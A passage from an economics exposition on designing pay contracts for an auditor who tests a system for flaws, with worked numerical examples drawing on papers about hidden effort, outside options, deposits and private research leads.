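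Suppose the sponsor in the example pays 1 when the auditor reports its first clean test, and deducts that 1 from whatever the auditor earns later. An auditor that goes on to find the flaw still receives 10 in total, and one whose clean report proves right still receives 6. But an auditor that misses the flaw now keeps 1 instead of getting nothing. The last test therefore raises its pay by 9 in one case out of ten, an average gain of 0.9. This is less than the test costs, so the auditor skips it. The sponsor could restore the incentive only by raising the other payments.

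The auditor therefore has to finance the tests itself and can lose money. Among the sixteen systems in the example, it earns 9, 8 or 7 after costs on each of the seven whose flaw it finds, depending on when it finds the flaw, and 3 on each of the eight sound ones. On the one flawed system that passes all three tests, it loses the 3 it spent on testing, even though it did everything the contract asked. A small firm that needs cash, or one that dislikes risk, could find these terms hard to accept, but the model leaves out both concerns.

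### Better tests can cost more

Gerardi and Maestri find that the auditor's rent is U-shaped in the quality of the test. It is very high for poor tests, falls as they improve, and then rises again without limit as they approach perfection. The figures below are for three tests that cost 1 each and a flaw with probability 1/2.

| Chance that a test catches a present flaw | Rent from hidden effort alone | Extra rent from hidden results | Total rent |
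|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 11 | 11.17 |
| 0.4 | 1.22 | 3.5 | 4.72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 2.25 | 16.25 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 2.11 | 56.11 |

With a poor test, an honest auditor knows little more than one that guesses, so the sponsor has to offer a large clean payment to stop it guessing. A good test makes guessing less attractive because the auditor can probably learn the truth at a small cost. But clean results from a good test are also very informative. With a 0.9 chance of detection, two clean tests lower the probability of a flaw from one half to about 1 in 100, and the sponsor has to offer about 112 for a finding to make the third test worthwhile. That payment tempts the auditor to skip the early tests and look for the flaw later, when it is supposed to be nearly ruled out.

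The right-hand side of the U depends on the sponsor insisting on three tests, which it would rarely want to do when each test is this good. The rent for a single test is c/a, which always falls as the test improves. If catching the flaw is worth 16 to the sponsor and each test has a 0.9 chance of detecting it, the sponsor's gain after paying the auditor is about 5.1 with one test and about 0.3 with two.

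### Why the sponsor buys too few tests

The rent grows with the number of tests, and the sponsor counts it as a cost, so the sponsor stops buying tests while another one would still be worth more than it costs to run. In the running example, where a catch is worth 16, the sponsor has these choices.

| Tests bought | Payment for a correct finding | Payment for a correct clean report | Expected payment | Rent | Sponsor's gain | Sponsor's gain if it could see the work |
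|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.75 | 3 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 7.375 | 5 | −0.375 | 4.625 |

A sponsor that could see the auditor's work would buy three tests, but one that cannot see it does best with two and would lose money on three. The third test has a one in sixteen chance of catching the flaw and is worth running if a catch is worth at least 10. But it adds 2.625 to the sponsor's expected bill, so the sponsor will buy it only if a catch is worth at least 42. If the value is between 10 and 42, the audit ends too early, even though the auditor has kept to the contract.

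The sponsor cannot avoid this by choosing the number of tests at random and hiding it from the auditor. Gerardi and Maestri show that a secret draw between two and three tests costs exactly the average of the two-test and three-test contracts.

### How far the result carries

The sponsor must pay even more if a clean report prevents anyone from learning the truth. Gerardi and Maestri give the example of an oil company that never drills at a site because its geologists advise against it. The sponsor must then pay the same for every clean report, right or wrong. Under their conditions, the auditor in the three-test example gets 6 for any clean report and 16 for a correct finding, and the rent rises from 5 to 8. Because a clean report now earns money even when the flaw is present, the reward for a finding must be larger to keep the auditor testing, which in turn makes guessing more attractive.

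If a test only rarely shows a flaw in a sound system, the same conditions determine the best contract, and the payments approach those above as the rate of false alarms goes to zero. Gerardi and Maestri have only preliminary findings for tests that are often wrong in both directions. In their analysis, the rents still seem to grow with the length of the audit, but the two doubt that a general formula exists because the conditions that matter may change from case to case.

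The model also assumes that the auditor never has a better offer and knows no more than the sponsor when it signs the contract. Both assumptions matter a great deal for an outside auditor.

### Is one final report enough?

Without discounting, the three-test contract pays the same no matter when the auditor reports. The sponsor could therefore drop the progress reports and ask one question after the last period, paying 10 for a correct "flaw" and 6 for a correct "no flaw". This is a V-shaped scoring rule. The point of the V is at a 3/8 probability of a flaw, where both answers have the same expected pay (10 × 3/8 = 6 × 5/8). With a single test the point was at the prior of 1/2, but with three tests it moves towards the beliefs the auditor will hold later in the audit.

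Li and Libgober ask when such a fixed rule gets as much work out of the auditor as any contract whose rewards depend on the date of the report. Their sponsor has a reward of limited size to give, such as an endorsement that helps the auditor's reputation, and wants as many tests as possible for it, whereas Gerardi and Maestri's sponsor wants the lowest bill.

The tests are also more general. Each test may turn up a sign, after which further testing reveals nothing new. A sign can be a warning, which makes the flaw more likely, or a reassurance, which makes it less likely, and it may leave some doubt. If a test turns up no sign, the flaw becomes somewhat less likely or stays as likely as before. As in Gerardi and Maestri's model, the auditor works unobserved, and it can hide or invent signs.

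The sponsor cannot raise the rewards as the auditor loses hope, because the auditor could again sit idle and wait for the higher ones. Li and Libgober prove that in the best dated contract, the reward available to an auditor that has found nothing can only fall over time. The part that pays if the flaw is present falls first, and once it reaches zero, the part that pays if the flaw is absent begins to fall.

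Suppose, in a variant of the running example, that the flaw has probability 3/4 and the sponsor can pay at most 10. If the sponsor offers 10 for either correct report, the auditor expects to earn 7.5 by announcing the flaw without testing and about 7.1 from the best plan that includes any testing, so it runs no tests. If the sponsor lowers the payment for a correct finding to about 4.67, the auditor expects 3.5 from either a guess or three honest tests, and the sponsor gets three tests. After three clean results, the flaw has probability 3/11, and an offer of 10 for a finding would make a fourth test worthwhile. But the sponsor can't plan to make that offer, because an auditor who expected it would skip the first three tests, wait for the higher payment and announce the flaw.

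If an auditor starts with a probability of 3/4 that the flaw exists, one clean test lowers it to 3/5. Had the probability been 3/5 at the outset, the same sponsor could have paid for three tests, which lead to the same final belief as four tests from 3/4. So the sponsor can pay for the first three of these four tests or for the last three, but no contract covers all four.

### Three cases where a fixed rule does as well

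Li and Libgober identify three kinds of testing in which tying rewards to timing does not make the auditor work any harder, however long the audit lasts and whatever the tests cost.

- Finding nothing is uninformative. Signs turn up equally often in flawed and sound systems, and only their content matters. The auditor's belief stays at the prior until a sign appears, so the V-shaped rule with its point at the prior gives the strongest incentive in every period.
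- Every sign is conclusive. A warning proves that the flaw is present and a reassurance proves that it is absent. The best fixed rule is again a V, with the full reward for a correct "no flaw" and an equal or smaller one for a correct "flaw".
- Only one kind of sign exists. A test can produce warnings but no reassurances, and the warnings may be unreliable.

The running example belongs to both of the last two cases, since its only sign is a conclusive finding.

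Dated rewards do not help when signs of a flaw are conclusive. Suppose the reward for a correct "no flaw" report falls over time, and the sponsor raises it to the full amount at every date. If there is no flaw, an auditor that stops now and reports "no flaw" gains from the increase. An auditor that keeps testing gains at least as much, because conclusive tests never mislead it into reporting a flaw in a sound system, and the later, lower rewards rise further. The change therefore never weakens the incentive to test, and the reward for "no flaw" no longer depends on the date. A similar replacement works for the "flaw" reward. When the flaw is present, lowering an early reward for "flaw" hurts an auditor that guesses "flaw" without testing, but it hurts an honest tester less because the tester may never find the flaw.

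When there is only one kind of sign and it is unreliable, the best fixed rule may need more than two answers. A warning late in the audit can leave the auditor very unsure whether there is a flaw, which makes both extreme answers unattractive. Li and Libgober show that the sponsor may do better by adding a middle answer that pays something whether or not there is a flaw. This weakens the incentive to test halfway through the audit, when it may be stronger than needed, but strengthens the incentive to start, because the auditor knows that an ambiguous result will still earn something.

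Varying the present value of pay by date can still save money in these cases. When δ is 0.9, Gerardi and Maestri's cheapest contract pays less in present value for later findings. A rule that kept the present value the same at every date could get the same three tests but would cost more.

### When the date matters

When signs are unreliable and can point either way, a fixed rule can fail to keep the auditor testing as long as a dated contract would. Li and Libgober compute an example with ten periods in which the flaw has probability 2/3. If the flaw is present, each test gives a warning with probability 1/3 and a reassurance with probability 1/10. If it is absent, a warning has probability 1/10 and a reassurance 1/5. Ten periods with neither sign lower the probability of a flaw from 0.67 to about 0.19. If the largest possible reward is 100 and a test costs between 4.1 and 4.9, a dated contract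 keeps the auditor working for all ten periods, but no fixed rule does.

The dated contract in this example starts with a generous reward for "no flaw" and reduces it later. The generous reward gets the auditor to begin work. But by the later periods "no flaw" has become the likely answer, and a high reward for it would tempt the auditor to stop testing and collect. Under a fixed rule, the auditor can choose any answer until the end, so after eight periods of work it could still choose the generous reward meant for someone who saw a reassurance in the first period. A dated contract prevents this because the early offer has expired by then.

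The argument that conclusive signs make dated rewards unnecessary assumes that an honest tester always collects the reward for "no flaw" when the system is sound. That assumption fails when signs are unreliable, because a tester may see a misleading warning, report a flaw and miss the reward. An auditor that stops testing and says "no flaw" would still collect it. Lowering the reward therefore hurts the idle auditor more than the working one, so it can strengthen the incentive to work.

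Li and Libgober also prove that a fixed rule gets strictly less testing than the best dated contract if the prior probability of a flaw is below one half, both kinds of sign are unreliable, finding nothing changes the auditor's belief only slowly, and the audit can last long enough. Their proof uses a dated contract that moves the point of the V along with the belief of an auditor that has found nothing. A correct "flaw" always earns the full reward. A correct "no flaw" earns the full reward times the current odds of a flaw, so it earns less as the flaw becomes less likely. The theorem's conditions are not all necessary, because a fixed rule also gets less testing in the numerical example, where the prior is 2/3.

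Audits with two periods never need dated rewards, because a fixed rule gets as much work as any other contract, whatever the signs are like. In longer audits, the theorem guarantees only one extra test from dated rewards, and that test may barely change beliefs. Its value depends on the sponsor's decision. Li and Libgober construct a case in which the sponsor will change its plans only if the probability of a flaw falls below a certain level, and no report under a fixed rule can bring it that low. The auditor's advice under a fixed rule is therefore worthless to the sponsor, but the extra test gives it some value.

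## What if the auditor can leave midway for something better?

Gerardi and Maestri's three-test contract, which pays 10 for a correct finding and 6 for a correct clean report, assumes that the auditor's outside option is worth nothing. If the auditor has other clients, or a buyer for what it finds, the sponsor must also give it a reason to stay after hiring it.

### An offer that stays open

Suppose another client offers work worth 4.9 to the auditor after its costs. The offer stays open throughout the audit, but the auditor must give up all pay from the sponsor to take it. Gerardi and Maestri do not consider this case, so the results below come from extending their example.

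After one clean test, the flaw has probability 1/3. The two remaining tests catch a present flaw with probability 3/4, so the auditor earns the 10 with probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. It earns the 6 if the system is sound, which has probability 2/3. The second test costs 1, and so does the third, which the auditor runs only if the second is clean (probability 5/6). The rest of the contract is therefore worth

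10 × 1/4 + 6 × 2/3 − (1 + 5/6) = 4.67.

The table gives the value at each stage, both for the original contract and for one that pays 6.35 for a correct clean report.

| Clean tests so far | Probability of a flaw | Continuation value, clean payment 6 | Continuation value, clean payment 6.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 | 5.175 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4.80 | 5.08 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 5.33 | 5.64 |

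The auditor is most likely to leave after the first clean test, when its chance of earning the 10 has fallen a lot and it still has two tests to pay for. Further clean tests lower that chance again, but they also leave fewer tests to run and make the clean payment more likely. The clean payment, which was meant to stop the auditor guessing, therefore also gives it a reason to stay. Under the bounty on proven findings, by contrast, the value of continuing falls with every clean test, because that bounty pays nothing for clean reports.

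If the auditor has an outside offer worth 4.9, it signs, runs one test, and leaves if the test is clean. Its expected payoff is 10 × 1/4 + 4.9 × 3/4 − 1 = 5.175, compared with 5 for completing the audit. The sponsor can infer from the departure that the first test was clean, but it doesn't get the other two tests. If catching the flaw is worth 50 to the sponsor, its expected gain falls from 14.5 to 10.

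To keep the auditor, the sponsor must raise the contract's value after one clean test by 0.233. The auditor then expects a 2/3 chance of collecting the clean payment, so raising that payment by 0.35 is enough. At the start of the audit, the system has only a 1/2 chance of being sound, so the increase adds 0.35 × 1/2 = 0.175 to the sponsor's expected bill.

A flat completion fee, which the sponsor would pay with any final report, would have to be 0.233, and the sponsor would bear that cost in full. The clean payment is cheaper because a clean test makes the auditor more confident of receiving it. Raising the payment for a finding is the worst choice, since a clean test makes that payment less likely. It would have to rise by 0.93, at an expected cost of 0.41, and the auditor would then do better by announcing the flaw without testing. The sponsor also cannot add a bonus for every clean report,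 right or wrong. A bonus of 0.31 would keep the auditor at an expected cost of 0.175, but an auditor that missed the flaw would collect it too, so the last test would bring in only 0.97 and cost 1.

A sponsor that wants only one test doesn't need to keep the auditor afterward. It can offer 8.9 for a correct finding and nothing for a clean report. The auditor is then just willing to run one test and take the other job if it finds nothing. It does not guess, because a guess earns 4.45 on average, less than the 4.9 the other job is worth. The sponsor expects to pay 2.225, less than the 3 it would pay for one test by an auditor with no other offers.

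### When the finding itself is for sale

The other client's offer was worth the same whatever the tests showed. The value of an outside option can also depend on the results, as when testers can sell a software vulnerability they find. Suppose a buyer will pay 12 for a finding if the auditor keeps it from the sponsor, and there is no other outside offer.

Under the original contract, the auditor would run the tests and sell whatever it found. The sponsor must therefore raise the payment for a correct finding to 12. But a guess is right half the time, so it now earns 6 on average. An honest auditor earns 12 × 7/16 = 5.25 from findings and spends 2.375 on tests, so a clean payment of w leaves it with

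5.25 + w/2 − 2.375.

With w = 6, honest testing is worth 5.875 to the auditor, who would rather invent a finding. To prevent this, the sponsor has to raise the clean payment to 6.25, which makes honest testing worth 6. The sponsor's expected payment then rises by 1, from 7.375 to 8.375, with 0.875 of the increase going to real findings and 0.125 to clean reports.

Above a price of 10, each additional 1 the buyer offers raises the sponsor's expected payment by 1/2, because an honest auditor must earn as much as one that guesses, and a guess earns half the payment for a finding. If a catch is worth 50 to the sponsor, the sponsor can afford to match an outside price of up to 39. Above that, it would do better not to commission an audit.

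The contract that pays 12 and 6.25 has continuation values of 6, 5.33, 5.20 and 5.56, so it would also keep an auditor with a standing offer of 4.9. A sponsor competing with both a buyer and another client does not have to pay for the two increases separately.

If the auditor can demonstrate the finding to the buyer, it can probably demonstrate it to the sponsor too. The sponsor can then require proof and drop the clean payment, which cuts its expected payment to 5.25. But after two clean tests that contract is worth only 0.2 to the auditor, so the auditor would leave for almost any other job.

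Matching the buyer's price works only if the auditor must choose between the sponsor and the buyer. An auditor that can sell a finding and report it afterwards collects both payments, so the sponsor cannot stop the sale by paying more. A sale is also harder to detect than a departure for another job. The seller can stay to the end, report three clean tests, and look like an honest auditor that missed the flaw. If it leaves early, the sponsor may not know whether it found nothing or found something valuable.

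### A regulator that cannot stop a company quitting

McClellan solves a more general version of the retention problem, for a regulator that sees every trial result but can't pay the drug company to continue. The evidence follows a random path that tends to rise if the drug works and to fall if it doesn't. Approving a good drug is worth 1 to both sides. Approving a bad one harms the regulator, but the company loses less and may even profit. The regulator commits in advance to a rule for approving or rejecting the drug.

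If the company could walk away only at the start, the regulator's best rule would be to approve the drug when the evidence reached a fixed upper threshold and reject it when the evidence fell to a fixed lower one. The regulator might have to make these thresholds more generous to get the company to begin, but it would have no reason to move them later.

A company that can quit midway will do so once the evidence is so poor that approval no longer seems worth the cost of further trials. Keeping the approval threshold fixed at that point helps neither side, because the regulator gets nothing if the company quits. If the regulator lowers the threshold a little, the company continues, and the drug may still gather enough evidence for an approval that benefits the regulator. McClellan proves that the best rule keeps the threshold fixed until the company is about to quit, then lowers it each time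 the evidence reaches a new low, by just enough to keep the company from quitting. The threshold never rises, even if the evidence recovers. If the evidence falls to a certain floor, further concessions would harm the regulator more than they help, so it lets the company quit.

An example calculated from McClellan's equations shows how large the concessions can be. Suppose that approval is worth 1 to the company whether or not the drug works, and that delay itself causes no loss. Suppose also that if the regulator required a 95% probability that the drug works, the company would quit when that probability fell to 30%. To keep the company testing until the probability falls to 20%, the regulator has to lower the requirement to about 85%. To keep it testing until 10%, the regulator has to lower the requirement to about 58%. Now suppose that the trials cost the regulator nothing and that it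 would rather reject any drug with less than a 75% chance of working. The requirement reaches 75% when the probability has fallen to about 15%, so the regulator lets the company quit there.

The concessions lead to more mistakes. One in twenty drugs approved at 95% does not work, compared with about one in seven at 85%. McClellan therefore predicts more wrong approvals among drugs approved after long trials, whereas with fixed thresholds the error rate would not depend on trial length.

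A regulator can lower the threshold without appearing to change its standards. Suppose a trial succeeds if the evidence rises by 10 points and fails if it falls by 4. If the company may run a second trial to the same standard after a failure, it starts from −4 and wins approval at 6 rather than 10. McClellan offers this as a reason regulators allow new trials after failed ones. Another example is the US Food and Drug Administration's 2018 proposal to relax the criteria for Alzheimer's drugs after many failures had discouraged companies from trying. This example fits the model only loosely, since those failures involved many different drugs and the model has only one.

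### A fast track for optimists

The company may know more than the regulator when the trials begin, for instance from its own laboratory work. The regulator would like to give a lower threshold to a company with good private evidence, but then every company would claim to have it.

McClellan's solution is a fast track. A company that reports high confidence gets a low approval threshold and a failure threshold. If the evidence falls to the failure threshold, the company may continue, but the approval threshold jumps to a level at which a pessimistic company would give up. The approval threshold then comes down again as the evidence reaches further lows.

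The jump hurts both sides when it happens, but it is the least harmful way to discourage false claims, because a company that privately doubts its drug thinks the evidence is more likely to fall far enough to trigger it. A truly confident company thinks the jump is unlikely and accepts the risk in exchange for a lower threshold at the start. The US fast-track programme, introduced in 1988, is similar. Companies apply before clinical trials begin, and the regulator may withdraw the designation if later results are disappointing.

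Higher trial costs always hurt the regulator when both sides have the same information, because they make it harder to keep the company from quitting. But if the company has private information, higher costs can help the regulator, because only a company that believes in its drug will pay for long trials.

### How much of this applies to an auditor

McClellan's rule for concessions is useful for any audit the auditor can abandon. The sponsor should find when the auditor would leave, offer just enough to prevent it, and accept that beyond some point the auditor is not worth keeping. The 0.35 increase in the clean payment follows this pattern, since it makes the contract worth exactly 4.9 when the auditor is most tempted to leave.

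The regulator's concession in McClellan's model, a lower approval threshold, does not apply directly to the audit. McClellan's company wants approval and becomes discouraged when the drug looks bad, whereas the auditor in the three-test contract has no stake in the system's release and becomes discouraged when the system looks sound. The closest equivalent would be accepting weaker proof of a flaw, but the sponsor would then pay for more false alarms. The sponsor can instead offer money, which McClellan's regulator cannot.

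Concessions are harder to target when the sponsor cannot see the auditor's results. The regulator sees when the evidence reaches a new low and responds with a concession. If the sponsor waited for a clean report before raising the payment for a finding, it would only encourage the auditor to delay its findings. The sponsor must therefore write the concession into the contract from the start and pay it even to auditors that would have stayed without it.

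Private information also makes the best plan harder to compute. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) deals with an agent that has no private information and whose only decision is whether to quit for good. If the agent has private information, such as how it values different outcomes, the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method for solving it is known.

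### Holding back pay

A sponsor can delay payment so that an auditor who leaves midway loses money. Liu (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Design*, studies a firm that wants a worker to come to the office. The firm sees whether the worker comes, but not the burden of coming, which varies randomly from day to day. If that burden includes giving up whatever else the worker could have done that day, the model also describes an auditor whose other offers come and go.

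In one of Liu's examples, the worker's cost of a day's work is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the work is worth 1.2 to the firm. With one day, the best wage is 0.6, and the worker comes 60% of the time. With two days, the firm can hold back the 0.6 that the worker earned on the first day and offer 1.1 at the end of the second. The new pay for the second day is only 0.5, the average cost of the work, but even a worker with the highest possible cost comes, because staying at home would forfeit the full 1.1.

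The firm can reuse the same withheld pay as an incentive on every later day. Liu shows that the best scheme generally begins with a trial period, in which the worker comes only when the cost is low and the firm holds back the pay. Once enough pay has built up, the worker comes every day, and the firm can pay for each day as it passes. A sponsor that hires the same auditor many times could copy this by withholding the fees for the first few audits. But a sponsor may not be able to tell whether the auditor ran a test, whereas Liu's firm can see whether the worker came.

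Within a single audit, delaying payment further may not help keep the auditor from leaving. Gerardi and Maestri's contract already pays everything at the end, and the auditor with an offer of 4.9 still leaves. After one clean test, the sponsor has no earned payment to withhold, because the auditor has only a chance of being paid later.

Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, describe a similar weakness in ordinary employment. They treat withheld wages as a trust fund that a worker loses if caught shirking. Suppose a day of shirking is worth 10 to the worker and carries a 1% chance of being caught. The worker will make an effort only with at least 10/0.01 = 1,000 to lose. If other jobs pay 100 a day and the firm offers no more in total, the fund takes ten days to reach 1,000 even if the firm withholds every wage, and the worker shirks until then.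 To get effort from the first day, the firm has to promise 1,000 more than the worker could earn elsewhere.

Akerlof and Katz suggest giving new workers tasks that the firm can easily monitor and moving them to other work once the fund has grown. An audit could likewise begin with tests that the sponsor can watch. Akerlof and Katz also note that a firm may not need to pay extra if dismissal carries enough stigma or changing jobs is costly enough.

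An auditor also needs money to live on while it waits. *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (2016) studies a rule under which a participant must never be behind at the end of any round. Suppose the sponsor in the three-test example pays 1 for each test the auditor reports clean, and the auditor keeps this money whatever happens later. An auditor that misses the flaw then keeps 3. To make the last test worth running, the sponsor must pay 10 more than that for a finding, or 13 in total. But the auditor could now invent two clean tests, keep the 2, and announce the flaw, which would earn it 7.5 on average. Honest testing has to earn as much, so the total for a correct clean report rises to 8. This protection raises the sponsor's expected payment from 7.375 to 9.875.

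Delaying payment also has a drawback if the auditor is less patient than the sponsor. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, weigh this drawback against the better evidence about the agent's work that arrives over time. In the paper's 2019 version, the sponsor should pay sooner on average when the agent has a better outside option. The sponsor may pay on two dates, first mainly to persuade the agent to sign and later to reward good work. The agent in that model acts only once, at the start, whereas an auditor that still has tests to run could take an early payment and leave. Early pay therefore helps with the initial participation constraint but not with the interim one.

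### Deposits

An auditor who pays a deposit at the start, and loses it by quitting, has a reason to stay. In Liu's example, a worker pays the firm $100, which the firm returns if the worker comes to the office the next day. Coming will cost the worker between $0 and $10, and the firm pays $5, the average. A risk-neutral worker accepts these terms before knowing the cost, then comes even if it turns out to be $10. A large enough deposit makes quitting unprofitable at every later moment, so the only participation constraint that still matters is that the auditor must be willing to accept the contract at the start.

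Liu's three-day example shows how much a deposit can be worth. The worker's cost is between 1 and 2 each day, and a day's work is worth 2 to the firm. The firm earns 0.75 if it sets a separate wage for each day, 1.01 under the best scheme with withheld pay, and 1.5 if it can take a deposit.

In the three-test audit, a refundable deposit of 0.233 would keep the auditor from leaving for an offer of 4.9. The sponsor would return the deposit with any final report, so it would save the 0.175 that the higher clean payment costs. The terms would have to be harsher to deter secret sales, because an auditor that had sold a finding could file a clean report and get its deposit back. The sponsor would have to keep the deposit whenever a clean report proved wrong. An honest auditor would then lose its deposit in one audit out of sixteen, when all three tests missed the flaw.

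Limited liability rules out deposits by assumption, and Akerlof and Katz observe that employers rarely ask for them in practice. Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986) argue indirectly that something must limit deposits. Monitoring workers is expensive and demanding a larger deposit is free, so firms that could take deposits of any size would demand huge ones and spend nothing on monitoring, yet firms spend a great deal on it. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) conclude that the most plausible reasons for the limit are legal restrictions on penalty clauses and the damage harsh punishments do to morale.

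The party that holds the deposit can also cheat. Häfner, Haeusle and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Compensation in Competitive Labor Markets with Heterogeneous Employers and Workers*, cite earlier papers in which employers falsely accuse workers to keep the workers' money. In their model, workers put down a stake and receive a bonus once the quality of the work is known. They argue that some online labour markets can avoid false accusations because they can verify the work objectively and commit the employer to paying. An audit would need something similar, such as a third party that holds the deposit and decides whether the auditor met its terms. Withheld pay carries the same risk, which Akerlof and Katz set aside by assuming that firms are completely honest.

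A dispute over a deposit may also be hard to settle. *Conflict with Quitting Rights* models two parties, one of whom knows something the other does not, who can go to court if their negotiations fail. If either can quit the negotiations at any stage, no settlement scheme that pays for itself can guarantee both of them what they would expect from litigation.

### Exclusive contracts

The sponsor could instead forbid the auditor from taking other work or selling its findings until the audit is over. If this ban were enforceable, the auditor with an offer of 4.9 would still sign, because the contract is worth 5 at the start. The sponsor would then get all three tests without raising any payment.

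The same clause would drive away an auditor with better prospects. If the auditor's other work is worth 5.5, it would accept the ordinary contract, because running one test and leaving if the result is clean is worth 5.625. It would refuse an exclusive contract worth 5. A sponsor that values a catch at 50 would then get no audit, rather than a single test with an expected gain of 10 for the sponsor.

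The law may not enforce exclusivity in any case. Compte and Jehiel (2007), in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, point out that most labour contracts let employees quit after signing. Employers are usually less free to replace workers than workers are to leave. A ban on selling findings has a different weakness, since the sponsor can enforce it only after discovering a sale.

Even an enforceable clause can reduce the quality of the auditor's work. In *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, Dworczak and Muir (2023) study someone who invests first and then bargains with a party that sets the terms. That party can take part of the return, which discourages the investment. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Dworczak and Muir ask which rights the investor should have, since those rights determine its options if it rejects the terms. An auditor that builds better testing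 tools faces the same problem if an exclusive contract ties it to one sponsor, because it cannot take the tools to another client.

If the auditor stays free to leave, the sponsor has to guess how good the auditor's other offers are. Suppose some auditors have an offer of 4.9, the rest have none, and the sponsor cannot tell them apart. Raising the clean payment to 6.35 costs 0.175 per audit, whether or not the auditor has the offer. Keeping an auditor that would have left is worth 4.5 to the sponsor that values a catch at 50, so the increase pays for itself if more than about 4% of auditors have the offer. Below that share, the sponsor does better to let those auditors leave, even though both sides would gain if they stayed at the right price. Compte and Jehiel, in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, prove a general result of this kind for bargaining. Some inefficiency is unavoidable when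 each party privately knows its own outside option, can always insist on getting at least that much, and no outsider subsidizes the deal.

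## What if the auditor hides a lead or knows its own skill better than the sponsor?

In the three-test example, a test either proves the flaw or shows nothing. Real testing also produces results in between, such as a crash that the auditor can't yet reproduce. The auditor can infer from such a lead that more work is likely to prove the flaw, but the sponsor has no way to check the lead.

Li studies how to pay for research when leads are private. In the paper's main illustration, a scientist develops a drug that may not work. The scientist may see a lead, which is an encouraging result that nobody else can interpret, and may later achieve a success that anyone can verify, such as a trial showing that the drug works. Li does not discuss audits, so the audit figures below come from extending the model. In the extension, the lead is a suspicious result, and the success is a reproducible exploit,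 meaning an input that triggers the flaw on demand.

### Why the auditor hides a lead

Suppose that in the running example each test of a flawed system also has a 1/2 chance of giving a suspicious result, or lead, whether or not it produces an exploit. Sound systems never produce exploits or leads. Among sixteen systems, eight of them flawed, the first test yields an exploit on four of the flawed ones. Of the other four, two give a lead and two show nothing. An auditor with a lead is certain the system is flawed. An auditor that has seen nothing has one of ten systems, two of them flawed, so its probability of a flaw is 1/5.

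The sponsor pays a bounty only for an exploit. It wants a second test even if the first shows nothing, and a third only if the auditor has a lead. If the sponsor could see leads, it would work out the bounties as follows:

- With a lead, each test has a 1/2 chance of producing an exploit, so a bounty of 2 covers its cost of 1.
- Without a lead, the second test has a 1/10 chance, so the bounty must be 10.
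- The first bounty must also be 10. An auditor that skipped the first test would still have a 1/4 chance of an exploit in the second period and would expect to earn 10 × 1/4 − 1 = 1.5, so an honest first test must earn at least as much.

This contract fails when leads are private, because lowering the bounty after a lead saves the sponsor money but gives the auditor a reason to hide the lead. If the auditor gets a lead from the first test and reports it, the bounty drops to 2 and the next test earns nothing after its cost. If the auditor hides the lead, the bounty stays at 10 and the next test earns 10 × 1/2 − 1 = 4.

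An auditor has no reason to fake a lead here. If it has seen nothing and claims a lead, it is offered the bounty of 2, which is worth only 0.2 to it on average, less than the next test costs. Li proves that a sponsor gains nothing from having hard evidence for every lead, because evidence prevents an auditor from inventing a lead but not from hiding one.

### Why the sponsor can stop asking

An auditor will report a lead honestly only if the contract makes reporting it worth at least as much as hiding it. Li shows that the sponsor should pay no more for leads than this requires, because higher payments would attract auditors that secretly skipped tests or are hiding a lead. If successes sometimes occur in unpromising projects too, an auditor that skipped earlier tests, and so is still hopeful, expects more leads per success than an honest one does. An auditor hiding an earlier lead already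 has one to report. Both gain more from payments for leads than an honest auditor does, so the sponsor shifts pay from leads to successes until any further shift would make the auditor hide its lead.

At that point, reporting and hiding a lead are worth the same to the auditor. The sponsor can achieve this without any reports by offering the same bounty in each period whether or not the auditor has claimed a lead. A lead settles the question, so all auditors who have one hold the same belief, no matter when they found it, and value the remaining bounties equally. One schedule therefore works for all of them.

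In the example, the sponsor could announce bounties of 10, 10 and 2 for the three periods. The auditor's rent would then be 2, compared with 1.5 when leads are visible. But the first bounty is now higher than it needs to be. The first test has a 1/8 chance of producing a lead without an exploit, and that lead is worth 4, which adds 0.5 to the value of testing. Lowering the first bounty from 10 to 8 removes that 0.5. The final schedule is 8, 10 and 2, and the rent is back to 1.5.

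Whether the auditor has a lead still determines how long it works. In the third period, an auditor that has seen nothing has only a 1/34 chance of finding an exploit, so it stops. For an auditor with a lead, a bounty of 2 is just enough to make it willing to run the third test.

Li compares this kind of schedule to grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency reads annual progress reports to decide whether a project should continue, but it generally sets each year's amount when it makes the award. The practice fits the model, though a public agency may have other reasons to fix its budgets in advance.

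### Why the bonuses rise and then drop

Li proves that the best schedule always has two stages. In the research stage, the bonus for success rises each period, and even an agent without a lead keeps working. In the development stage that follows, the bonus is low and constant, and only an agent with a lead continues.

The research-stage bonus rises because a private lead is worth more the earlier it comes, as its holder can then work for more periods at the generous research-stage bonuses. The hope of finding a lead therefore partly motivates the agent at the start, and the bonus has to grow as that hope becomes less valuable. Discouragement from finding nothing doesn't explain the rise, since the research-stage bonus is constant when leads are visible and there is no discounting.

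In Li's numerical example, a project is promising with probability 3/4. A period of work costs 1 and brings success with probability 1/2 if the project is promising and 1/10 if it is not. Only promising projects produce leads, with probability 1/10 per period. The best schedule pays 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for success in the first three periods and 2 from then on. A lead is then worth 1.23 to the agent if it comes in the first period, 0.84 in the second, and nothing in the third. After three periods without news, the agent's chance of success in the next period is about 0.21, so a bonus of 2 is far too small to keep it working. An agent with a lead still has a chance of 1/2, so the same bonus exactly covers the cost of another period's work.

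### What private leads cost

In the audit example, the rent is 1.5 whether or not the sponsor can see leads. This result is special to systems in which only a flaw can produce an exploit. Li shows that private leads cost the sponsor nothing in such systems, although the sponsor can no longer use the contract that cuts the bounty after a report.

When successes can also occur in unpromising projects, private leads hurt the sponsor if the best research stage with visible leads would last more than two periods. The loss may be tiny, as in Li's three-period example, where the agent's rent works out at 0.618 with private leads and 0.616 with visible ones. The sponsor may also respond by shortening the research stage, which can hurt the agent too. In another of Li's examples, the sponsor shortens it from six periods to five when leads are private, and the agent's expected earnings fall from 0.35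 to 0.21.

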